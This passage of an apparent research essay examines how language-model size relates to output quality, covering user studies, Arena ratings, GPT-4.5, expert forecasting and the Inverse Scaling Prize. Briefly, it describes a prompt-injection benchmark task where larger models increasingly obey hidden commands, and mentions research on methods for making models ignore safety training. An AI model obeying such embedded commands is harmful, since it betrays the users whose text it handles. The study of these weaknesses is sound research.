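A second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes each and included writing reports and interpreting statistical tests. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the time by about 6%, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31).

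Merali had experts grade the quality of the models' own answers alongside the work of people who used those models. This comparison covered only tasks that needed no outside tools.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 | – |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | +0.51 points across all models |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 | +0.51 points across all models |
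| People using any of the models | About 4.35 | No measurable change |

People improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse, so a clear difference between the models' own answers disappeared from the finished work. This happened even though a grade of 5 or more doubled participants' pay. Merali's explanation is that people can't improve work that is more than slightly better than their own. Another possibility is that some participants gave the model only part of the task, and so never saw its best answer.

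The translators' grades did rise with compute, so this doesn't happen in every job. Whether it happens may depend on how much of the model's text people keep.

### From a preference rating to a win rate

Arena and similar sites use a rating system to turn people's votes into one number per model. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

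With a 50-point gap, the higher-rated model is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%, of votes. If a developer's large model had a rating of 1,450 and its small model 1,400, voters would still prefer the small model's answer about 43% of the time.

A win rate of 57% could mean that the larger model is slightly better on every request. It could also mean that the two models' answers are equally good on 86% of requests, so people choose at random, and that people always prefer the larger model's answer on the other 14%. The last column of the table shows this second case for each gap.

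| Rating gap | Win rate | Share of requests with a clear winner, if the rest are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% | 3% |
| 50 points | 57% | 14% |
| 100 points | 64% | 28% |
| 200 points | 76% | 52% |
| 400 points | 91% | 82% |

One person would need about 200 comparisons to clearly distinguish a 57% win rate from an even split. Few people compare two models that often, so most users' impressions of a 50-point gap depend largely on chance.

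A rating gap between two sizes of one family also reflects differences other than size. Voters may favour a longer answer, a friendlier tone or neater formatting, all of which a developer can change without adding parameters. A fairer comparison would ask both models for answers of the same length and format, or adjust for these differences statistically. In early 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On GPT-4.5* that he already considered Arena "mostly useless" because of gaming, though he was surprised it had held up so long.

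### The case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented the company's largest model at the time. OpenAI did not publish its size. Hackenburg and colleagues used an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for its training, ten times the estimate for GPT-4 and about 5.5 times that for GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users knew.

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, but the margins varied widely. The table also includes o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

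| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | – |
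| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

OpenAI's human testers also preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three sets, equivalent to rating gaps of about 47, 94 and 49 points. Mowshowitz noted that these rates were not very high and wanted the test repeated with a button for "about the same". The button would have helped show whether GPT-4.5 was slightly better on most queries or much better on a few.

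The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran five public polls. According to Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, Karpathy posted two answers to each prompt, one of them from GPT-4.5, and kept their sources secret for eight hours. The Investing.com article *GPT-4.5* lists the results.

| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 over GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| A comic exchange of insults between the two models | 56% |
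| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| A to-do list for a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

Karpathy was surprised, because he thought GPT-4.5 was better in subtle ways such as tone. The polls are weak evidence against that view, however many people voted, because they covered only five pairs of answers, all humorous or literary. A model whose answer most people prefer on 57% of prompts would still lose at least four out of five polls about 11% of the time.

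Some people blamed the voters' taste. A reader commenting on *On GPT-4.5* thought it was more obvious that the answers were very similar and bad in the same way, with unfunny jokes and clumsy verse. The reader recalled that with GPT-3 and GPT-4, people had quickly found clear examples of things the older model could not do.

Results on other human measures were also mixed. In Hackenburg's conversations, GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points, compared with 8.6 for an older version of GPT-4o and 11.8 for a newer one. Users could notice how slow GPT-4.5 was. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that it took 112 seconds to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, puts its price at 10 to 15 times GPT-4o's and calls the model "not very interesting".

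Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes a podcast in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the project with three of the people who built GPT-4.5. The team had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and began planning about a year before training started. In preparation, they did smaller test runs to check which improvements would persist at scale, and they used scaling laws to guide the work.

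The builders had a method for forecasting the average improvement, but not the particular abilities it would bring, and some results surprised them. Different parts of their work scaled in unexpected ways, and changes made during training helped more than they had predicted. One speaker said that the model had nuanced abilities "that were not in anyone's bingo card". Another remark was that people liked the model "much more than we thought".

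GPT-4.5's reception shows that a developer can't assume users will value a model in proportion to its training compute. Lockwood considers the model further evidence that scaling laws have failed, but its reception is poor evidence for that, because scaling laws predict loss and users were judging jokes, facts, speed and price.

### Why the visible difference depends on the task

When two models can both do what a user asks, the user notices at most a difference in style. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap* describes asking GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o for a short poem about a rainy afternoon in New York. The reviewer found the poems "amazingly similar". In a blind test, two of three friends preferred GPT-4.5's poem, and the third liked GPT-4o's rhyme scheme better.

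The difference between larger and smaller models is much clearer on questions about rare facts. For example, the larger gpt-oss model scored 37 points higher than the smaller one on moderately obscure facts. But if one request in 20 needs such a fact, that lead amounts to only about two more correct answers per 100 requests. To notice the difference, users also have to recognize the wrong answers, which can sound just as confident as the right ones.

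The same commenter on Mowshowitz's post found that earlier generations differed mostly in obscure or tricky cases, which people had to look for. The commenter thought that clear wins for the larger model are usually very hard to find when compute differs only twofold. This is one person's impression, but it fits the small effects in the experiments.

Long tasks can also expose a difference, because small errors accumulate over many steps. Merali's study of professionals provides little support for this. Each year of model progress saved them 10.7% of their time on analysis and writing but only 4.8% on tasks with several steps and outside tools, and the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. But they used the models through a chat window with limited access to tools, so they had to carry out many of the steps themselves. Giving the whole task to the model would be a better test.

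### Parameters, compute or a new generation

Only some of this evidence is about parameter count. The table converts each result to a doubling of whatever the researchers measured.

| Evidence | Measure of scale | What else differed | Effect of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single political messages | Parameters | Model family and some training text | +0.9 points of persuasion |
| Political conversations, open models | Training compute | Model family, and the mix of parameters and text | +0.6 points of persuasion |
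| Translation | Training compute | Developer, release date and later training | About 4% less time |
| Consulting, analysis and management | Training compute | Developer, release date and later training | About 2% less time, very uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o | None published | Nearly everything | Can't be calculated |

The study of single messages is the most direct evidence on parameters. Its result held when the researchers accounted for differences between model families. The conversation study also includes some comparisons between models whose training compute differs only because of their parameter counts, such as the three Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on 15 trillion tokens.

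The work experiments separate size from other progress less well, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time savings among professionals to compute and the rest to better algorithms. But the calculation behind the compute figure does not hold release date constant, so the figure may include some of the benefit of newer methods. The uncertainty in that figure also makes the split uncertain.

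GPT-4.5 differs from GPT-4o in even more ways. OpenAI increased compute and data, changed the architecture, and used new methods in later training. Its win rates of 57% to 63% measure the combined effect of these changes, and a version of GPT-4o with more parameters but the same training could have done better or worse.

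## Can experts predict the effect of size?

Experts can usually predict whether a larger model will do better on average, but little evidence suggests that they can predict how much better without a formula, or which abilities will change. No published study seems to have asked experts what halving or doubling a model's parameters would do to its output, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests in which people guessed the results of other experiments, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and public predictions about models that did not exist yet.

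A forecast about size has to cover the direction, amount and detail of the change in output quality, for example when a developer halves Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and trains the smaller model on the same text.

- **Direction:** will the smaller model be better or worse on average? Nearly any specialist would say worse, and every fitted formula agrees.
- **Amount:** how much worse? The formulas give a rise in loss of about 0.022 nats. It is hard to see how anyone would arrive at that number by intuition.
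- **Detail:** which questions will the smaller model now get wrong? No formula answers this, so experts would be most useful here if they could do it.

### Guessing the results of experiments

In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020), Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues compared specialists with a statistical predictor called NLPERF. They asked ten machine-translation researchers, each with at least three published papers on the subject, to predict how well a system would translate TED talks into English from various languages. The participants guessed the system's BLEU score from facts about each language and its training data, such as the number of sentences. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and scores typically run from 1 to 40.

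The participants guessed once with only this information and once with the system's results for other languages as well. NLPERF, which combines many small decision trees, learned from the same past results.

| Predictor | Typical error in BLEU points |
|---|---|
| Guessing the average every time | 12.64 |
| Specialists without past results | 9.38 |
| Specialists with past results | 7.29 |
| NLPERF | 6.04 |

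The specialists' knowledge clearly helped, since they beat the average even without past results. But only one of the ten did about as well as NLPERF. NLPERF was weak at extrapolation, however. When Xia and colleagues changed the amount of training text, its error was 1.83 points for Turkish but 9.97 for Portuguese, because it had been fitted to few results as high as the Portuguese ones.

All the translations came from a single type of model, so nobody had to predict the effect of size. In a newer test, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They didn't have to predict the effect of size either, because the pairs compared methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, rather than two sizes of one model.

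The test had 45 pairs on five topics, with five researchers assigned to each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and the group spent an average of nine minutes on each answer. A majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 older pairs and that could look up earlier papers. It was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4%.

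With only 45 pairs, someone guessing at random would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. The trained model also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is much stronger evidence that it had learned something. The experts' most favourable figure is 60%, from taking the best researcher on each topic. Wen and colleagues identified those researchers using the same 45 pairs, so the figure partly reflects luck.

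Without the special training, models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, although the scoring counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Newer models do better without such training, at least on a different kind of question. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, such as adding a second predictor and averaging the two. They ran the experiments and asked five models to predict the new scores. Removing failed runs left 269 changes.

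| Model | Correct direction | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

The models predicted the direction of a change in score much better than the amount. Some of the direction predictions may have been easy, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and a model could sometimes recognize those ideas. Accuracy also varied a lot by task. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

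Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For example, when a score improved by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But a careful forecaster who is unsure should underestimate large changes, since the largest results usually include some unforeseeable luck. A fairer check is how large the real change was, on average, when the model predicted a change of a given size. We can calculate this from the paper's figures by dividing R² by the slope of the fitted line, which gives 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, for Opus 5.5. A predicted improvement of 1 standard deviation therefore came with a real one of about 0.8 on average, so by this measure the predictions were slightly too extreme.

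That study had no human participants. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with people in *TasteVal*, but on designing experiments rather than predicting results. They gave 24 experienced researchers and 20 models the same kinds of open-ended problems, including training language models from scratch. Each participant described experiments in words, and a separate AI model wrote and ran the code. A participant could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

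The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small or very large. The tasks gave quick feedback, which helps a researcher who guesses badly at first and learns from the results. Someone who has to forecast the effect of doubling a model's size before an expensive training run can't correct mistakes this way.

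### A contest to find tasks that get worse with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize addressed the effect of size more directly. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual effect. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results.

Each entry consisted of at least 300 questions with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organizers then ran the questions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants could not access, to test whether an entrant had found a general weakness or just a quirk of GPT-3. Paid workers answered a sample of the questions and agreed with the winning entries' answers at least 98% of the time.

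The contest received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry won a second or grand prize, mainly because none gave strong enough evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

Eleven winners out of 99 entries is only a rough measure of the experts' success rate. It overstates their foresight because entrants could try many ideas on GPT-3 and submit only the ones that worked, but it also understates it because the judges rejected some entries for reasons other than the trend. The contest does show that people can find such tasks if they look, and that most of the winning trends carried over to other developers' models.

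McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by four likely causes:

- **Strong habits:** the model repeats familiar text instead of following the instruction. Asked to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", a larger model is more likely to write "fonder".
- **Copied mistakes:** the training text contains errors that people often make, and a larger model imitates them better.
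- **An easier task in the way:** the model solves a simpler problem that resembles the real one.
- **Misleading examples:** the prompt contains correct examples that happen to suggest a wrong rule.

The easier-task explanation also accounts for how a trend could later reverse. Take the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". A small model may not understand the format and will guess. A medium-sized one knows that a beagle is a dog but overlooks the "not", so it confidently picks the wrong answer. A large one notices the "not" as well. If u is the chance that a model understands the format and n is the chance that it then notices the "not", its accuracy is

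accuracy = 0.5 × (1 − u) + u × n

The table uses made-up values.

| Model | Understands the format (u) | Notices "not" (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 88% |

Both skills improve with size, but accuracy falls before it rises. A forecaster with results for only the small and medium models would predict the large one to do even worse.

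### What happened at 540 billion parameters

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four of the tasks. They fell and then rose again on six, and improved throughout on one.

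The table combines these results with the GPT-4 results that McKenzie and colleagues report for six of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Likely cause | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Strong habits | U-shaped | – |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Strong habits | U-shaped | Below chance |
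| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Strong habits | Worse | – |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Strong habits | Worse | – |
| Modus Tollens | Judge a valid logical argument | Copied mistakes | U-shaped | Near perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Easier task | Worse | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Easier task | U-shaped | – |
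| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Easier task | U-shaped | – |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Easier task | Worse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | U-shaped | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after repetitive examples | Misleading examples | Better | Near perfect |

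"U-shaped" overstates the recovery on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens, where the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest, which has about a billion parameters. Performance recovered strongly only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On the other four tasks, whether size helped or hurt depends on which two models we compare. Each PaLM model was also about eight times the size of the next smaller one, so the results don't show the effect of a single doubling.

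The prompts were also disputed. The first version of Wei's paper covered the four winners from the contest's first round and reported that three had reversed. Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organizers, objected that Wei and colleagues had changed some of the tasks. They had added a solved example to some prompts, which is a large hint, and in another they had removed some of the misleading examples that caused the problem. After they switched to the original prompts, two of the four reversed. The results for all 11 tasks use the original prompts, and Perez was satisfied with the revised method.

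A forecast about size that leaves out the prompt can get even the direction of change wrong. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size were nearly perfect on Modus Tollens. But McKenzie and colleagues found that adding examples lowered scores on Sig Figs for every model they tested this way.

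How the contest chose winners probably also made reversals more likely. It selected tasks on which scores were still falling at the largest model size available. This excluded tasks whose scores had already started to recover, so the winners included tasks whose scores were about to rise.

Performance can also improve with size and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, models have to copy a sentence that has a command hidden in it. They improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs of training compute, as they learned to copy the sentence correctly, then got worse as they became better at following the command. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have expected steady improvement.

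### Public predictions about larger models

A few people publicly made predictions about larger models and gave their reasons. The best-known example is the blogger Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which argued that much larger versions of the same kind of model would keep gaining abilities. Branwen had found it hard to believe that predicting text could produce intelligence in practice, even if it could in theory, but changed his mind after GPT-3. He asked what another 30% drop in loss would bring, given how many new abilities had come with the large drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

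Branwen was right that larger models would gain many abilities, but the figure of a 30% drop in loss is more doubtful. The published Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.0 nats for a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. A 30% drop would bring it to 1.4, but the formula's irreducible loss is 1.69, so the largest possible drop is about 16%. The comparison is rough because the training text differs, but it suggests that new abilities came from much smaller improvements in loss than Branwen had in mind.

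Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen mocked how people who had doubted that scaling would work now dismissed it as "boringly obvious". This shift is a good reason to give more weight to predictions written down beforehand.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of the argument, agreeing that the loss would keep falling and that a model that predicted text perfectly would need a large share of all human abilities. The disagreement was over how much larger a model would have to be to gain useful new abilities. Developers could build one a hundred times larger, but if the abilities needed many more orders of magnitude, the argument would have no practical consequences.

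The essay claimed that larger models mostly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have, making them more reliable and easier to bring out. Part of the evidence was that GPT-3, given some solved examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. A larger model may also score better because it is better at guessing the intended task from its prompt. The PaLM results fit this explanation well, since a single solved example stopped the decline on four tasks.

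But nostalgebraist also expected larger models to remain weak at abstract reasoning, and predicted that "little will come of it". TasteVal's results on designing experiments show that this was wrong about language models in general. It was closer to the truth about the effect of size alone, since the very large GPT-4.5 did far worse at competition mathematics than the reasoning model o3-mini. By the time the essay appeared, nostalgebraist no longer fully agreed with it.

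Lukas Finnveden made the most precise forecast, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). He took the scores of eight GPT-3 models of different sizes on 11 categories of tests and rescaled them so that guessing would score zero. He then plotted the scores against loss and extended the trend with both a straight line and an S-shaped curve. He thought the S-shaped curve was the more sensible middle estimate, though more likely to be too low than too high. He used the 2020 scaling laws to estimate how large a model would have to be to reach each loss.

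This is close to the two-step method that researchers later tested on OLMo 2. Finnveden also noticed that arithmetic and unscrambling words did not follow the trend of most other categories, and he did not extend a straight line for them. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, he later added PaLM's results to one of the forecast's graphs.

The weakest part of Finnveden's forecast was the scaling law. With unlimited text, the 2020 law gives a model of PaLM's size a loss of 1.47 nats, which is below the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula. Scores predicted from that law should therefore have been too high for very large models, even if the curve from loss to scores was right. Finnveden later redrew the graph with newer scaling laws. But he was right about the supply of text. He estimated that developers could use at least ten times the roughly one trillion tokens in the largest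 public collection, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion.

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated how suddenly AI would progress. OpenAI had suggested that GPT-4 would not have many more parameters than GPT-3. A commenter on the debate reasoned that OpenAI could easily afford a model ten times larger, so if it wasn't building one, adding layers had probably stopped improving "real output quality" at GPT-3's level.

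Another participant replied that GPT-3 had seen too little text and that OpenAI might simply be training the next model for longer. The Chinchilla formula, published a few months later, supports this reply. The table shows two ways of using ten times GPT-3's training compute.

| Change to GPT-3 | Drop in loss, published constants | Drop in loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 0.033 nats | 0.033 nats |
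| Ten times the text | 0.119 nats | 0.075 nats |

A developer could have had good reason not to add parameters even though adding them still improved the model. Output quality also kept improving beyond GPT-3's size, as PaLM's score on Word in Context showed. After GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky said on Lex Fridman's podcast that it had gone further than he had expected this kind of model to go.

Christiano had expected more layers and known training methods to bring steady improvement at tasks such as proving theorems and proposing machine-learning experiments, but not human-level performance within five years. He was right that models would improve but underestimated how much, at least for designing experiments, where TasteVal's best model overtook the human experts just under five years later. Developers had also invented new training methods by then, so size doesn't explain all of the difference.

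A later blog post, *A Bear Case*, predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that this pattern would continue up to GPT-6. Its author believed in scaling laws but argued that they measure prediction error rather than usefulness. GPT-6 Astra can now correctly predict the direction of most machine-learning experiments, which seems like more than a subtle improvement. But OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the progress came from scale.

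### What judgement adds to a formula

Experts have shown no ability to beat a well-fitted formula. Marin's scaling law predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, and no recorded human forecast is nearly as accurate. The translation specialists had years of experience and the same past results as NLPERF, but made larger errors.

An expert who is less accurate than a formula can still improve the forecast if the two make different mistakes. In the translation test, the typical error was 7.29 points for the specialists and 6.04 for NLPERF. If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging the two predictions would reduce the typical error to about 4.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would have a typical error of about 5.8 points. NLPERF alone would be more accurate than the average if the correlation were above about 0.64. Xia and colleagues did not test such a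 combination, so we don't know whether averaging would have helped.

Experts are also needed to decide whether a formula applies at all. Finnveden's choice of curve and his decision to leave some tests out mattered as much as the fitting. The person who suspected that GPT-3 had trained on too little text had noticed something that a curve based on parameters alone could not account for.

Knowing why a score falls can also help. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a decline caused by an easier task or by misleading examples should reverse once a model is capable enough, while one caused by strong habits is harder to predict. This fits the results fairly well. All three tasks on which PaLM clearly improved or recovered had one of the first two causes, and GPT-4 did very badly on Memo Trap, where the cause is habit. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still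 needs to be tested on new tasks.

Their one prediction about models they had not seen was that prompt injection would be among the problems most likely to keep getting worse with size. They reasoned that models learn to treat instructions, users' text and their own output as one stream of words. They added that developers could reduce the problem by marking these parts separately during training. A trend line fitted to existing models' scores would not account for that possibility.

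## What does size tell someone forecasting AI capabilities?

A parameter count is a poor guide to what a model can do unless the forecaster also knows when and how the developer trained it. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, each doubling between 70 and 405 billion parameters added about 1.4 points on a broad index of AI capabilities. The leading models now gain that much in about five weeks. People who forecast the best models' abilities therefore mostly extrapolate over time, which has worked fairly well over periods of up to a year, though some forecasts were too high and others too low.

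### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a larger model's general performance is predictable but its specific abilities are not. They considered this combination risky because predictable gains give developers a reason to pay for larger models, while nobody can list in advance the abilities those models will have, including harmful ones.

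Later work supports the claim about general performance and qualifies the claim about specific abilities. Formulas can now forecast scores on many individual tests to within a few points if smaller models of the same family already do better than guessing. But the abilities that matter most for safety planning are often ones that smaller models lack completely, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. No forecast can rule out such an ability, so the developer has to test for it during training and again before release.

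Some laws apply extra scrutiny to models above a certain scale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before training starts, while test results come only afterwards.

But a fixed threshold sorts models badly when training methods change. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, well above the threshold. A year later, Kimi K2's main training run took about 3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Yet Kimi K2 scores 140.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Llama scores 129.0, according to Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Act lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold, and the Commission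 would need that power to cover a model like Kimi K2.

### Newer small models and older large ones

A forecaster who ranked Gopher and Chinchilla by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions in March 2022, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In 2021, competitive forecasters had predicted that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, so Chinchilla's result came more than a year ahead of the forecast.

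The same thing has happened many times since. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and counts total parameters.

| Older, larger model | ECI | Newer, smaller model | ECI | Size ratio | Months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 109.7 | Mistral 7B | 111.8 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 2-70B | 113.6 | Llama 3-8B | 116.3 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | Gemma 3 27B | 130.8 | 15 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 140.6 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | 29 | 9 |

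Each score is uncertain by several points, so a lead as small as Mistral 7B's could be due to chance. In the last pair, the newer model, unlike the original Kimi K2, reasons before answering, which probably explains part of the gap.

Larger models still score higher when other things stay the same. In the original Llama family, going from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters added 4.0 points, and going from 32.5 to 65.2 billion added 2.8. The Llama 3.1 models, all trained on the same amount of text, gained 3.2 points per doubling between 8 and 70 billion parameters and 1.4 points per doubling between 70 and 405 billion. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, each of these doublings equals about five weeks to three and a half months of progress at the frontier. This comparison is rough because some of that progress comes from larger models.

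In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses this shift to argue against relying on scale. In her view, the relationship between scale and capability is becoming less predictable, and larger models aren't reliably better. For example, Epoch AI gives Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, a score of 111.7, nearly five points below the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model released seven months later.

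In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined Hooker's claim using results from a public leaderboard of open models. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceed, and how that score changed over time. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score reached 94% on the hardest questions of the mathematics test MATH, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. On both tests, the estimated benefit of extra parameters was greater at the end of the period than at the beginning.

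Hooker is right that models from different developers and years can't be ranked by size alone. But Zhang's result suggests that even developers who get the most out of each size do better with a larger model, especially on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Scores on MATH are already so high that there is little room left to show a difference.

### Better data and longer answers

Small models have improved partly because developers choose training text more carefully. The blogger Beren argued in August 2026 that this explains much of the apparent progress. A model trained on a random sample of the web learns forum styles and celebrity gossip before it learns any difficult mathematics, because gossip is far more common. The sample does contain difficult mathematics, but learning it takes a very large model and a lot of text. If the developer fills the training data with mathematics and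 code, a much smaller model can learn the same skills.

If models learn skills in order of frequency, as one theory holds, a model needs room for 4,000 skills to learn the 4,000th most common skill in ordinary web text. If the developer changes the training mixture so that this skill becomes the 500th most common, a model an eighth of the size can learn it. The smaller model will lack other skills as a result, which a benchmark of mathematics and code wouldn't reveal.

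Beren also points out that text that is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for a model to predict. A mathematics textbook is often easier to predict than a stranger's blog, since the blogger may wander off the subject or mention friends by name. So a developer doesn't need to teach the "easy" material first. But matching the data to the desired skills is getting harder, because people now want models to prove new theorems and carry out research, and the web contains few examples of either. Developers get more examples by paying people to produce them or by generating them with other models.

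Beren describes much of the post as "vibes" from experience with training models. It doesn't measure how much progress came from data, and it also credits better architectures, better optimizers and longer training. But changing the training text can change which abilities a model has at a given size, so a trend that a forecaster fits to older models may not hold for newer ones.

Operators can make up for a smaller model by using more computation on each answer. A model with 10 billion active parameters can write 10,000 tokens with about the same computation as a 100-billion-parameter model needs to write 1,000. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, while V3, which is the same size, scores 133.1. That 6.6-point gap is close to the 7-point gap between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, though R1 also had further training.

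In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) expects a larger model to outperform a smaller one as the computation allowed for each answer grows, because the smaller model may lose track of a long text or miss the complex patterns that harder problems require.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues put a number on how quickly small models catch up in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as

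density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its scores. Researchers estimate it by fitting one curve from size to loss and another from loss to benchmark score, then using both in reverse to convert a score into a size. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual one, so a 7-billion-parameter model that matches a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

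The highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, which is a factor of 11 over a year. At that rate, a task that needs 100 billion parameters today would need about 9 billion a year from now. The pairs of models in the table above imply that the required size halves even faster, every two to three months, but pairs picked because the small model won will always exaggerate the trend.

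The law has several weaknesses as a forecasting tool. Density depends on the benchmarks used to measure it, and developers choose training text with those benchmarks in mind. On tests of obscure facts, models of a given size have hardly improved, so a 9-billion-parameter model next year probably won't know what a 100-billion-parameter model knows today. The trend also follows the densest models of each period, so an ordinary small model may be well behind them.

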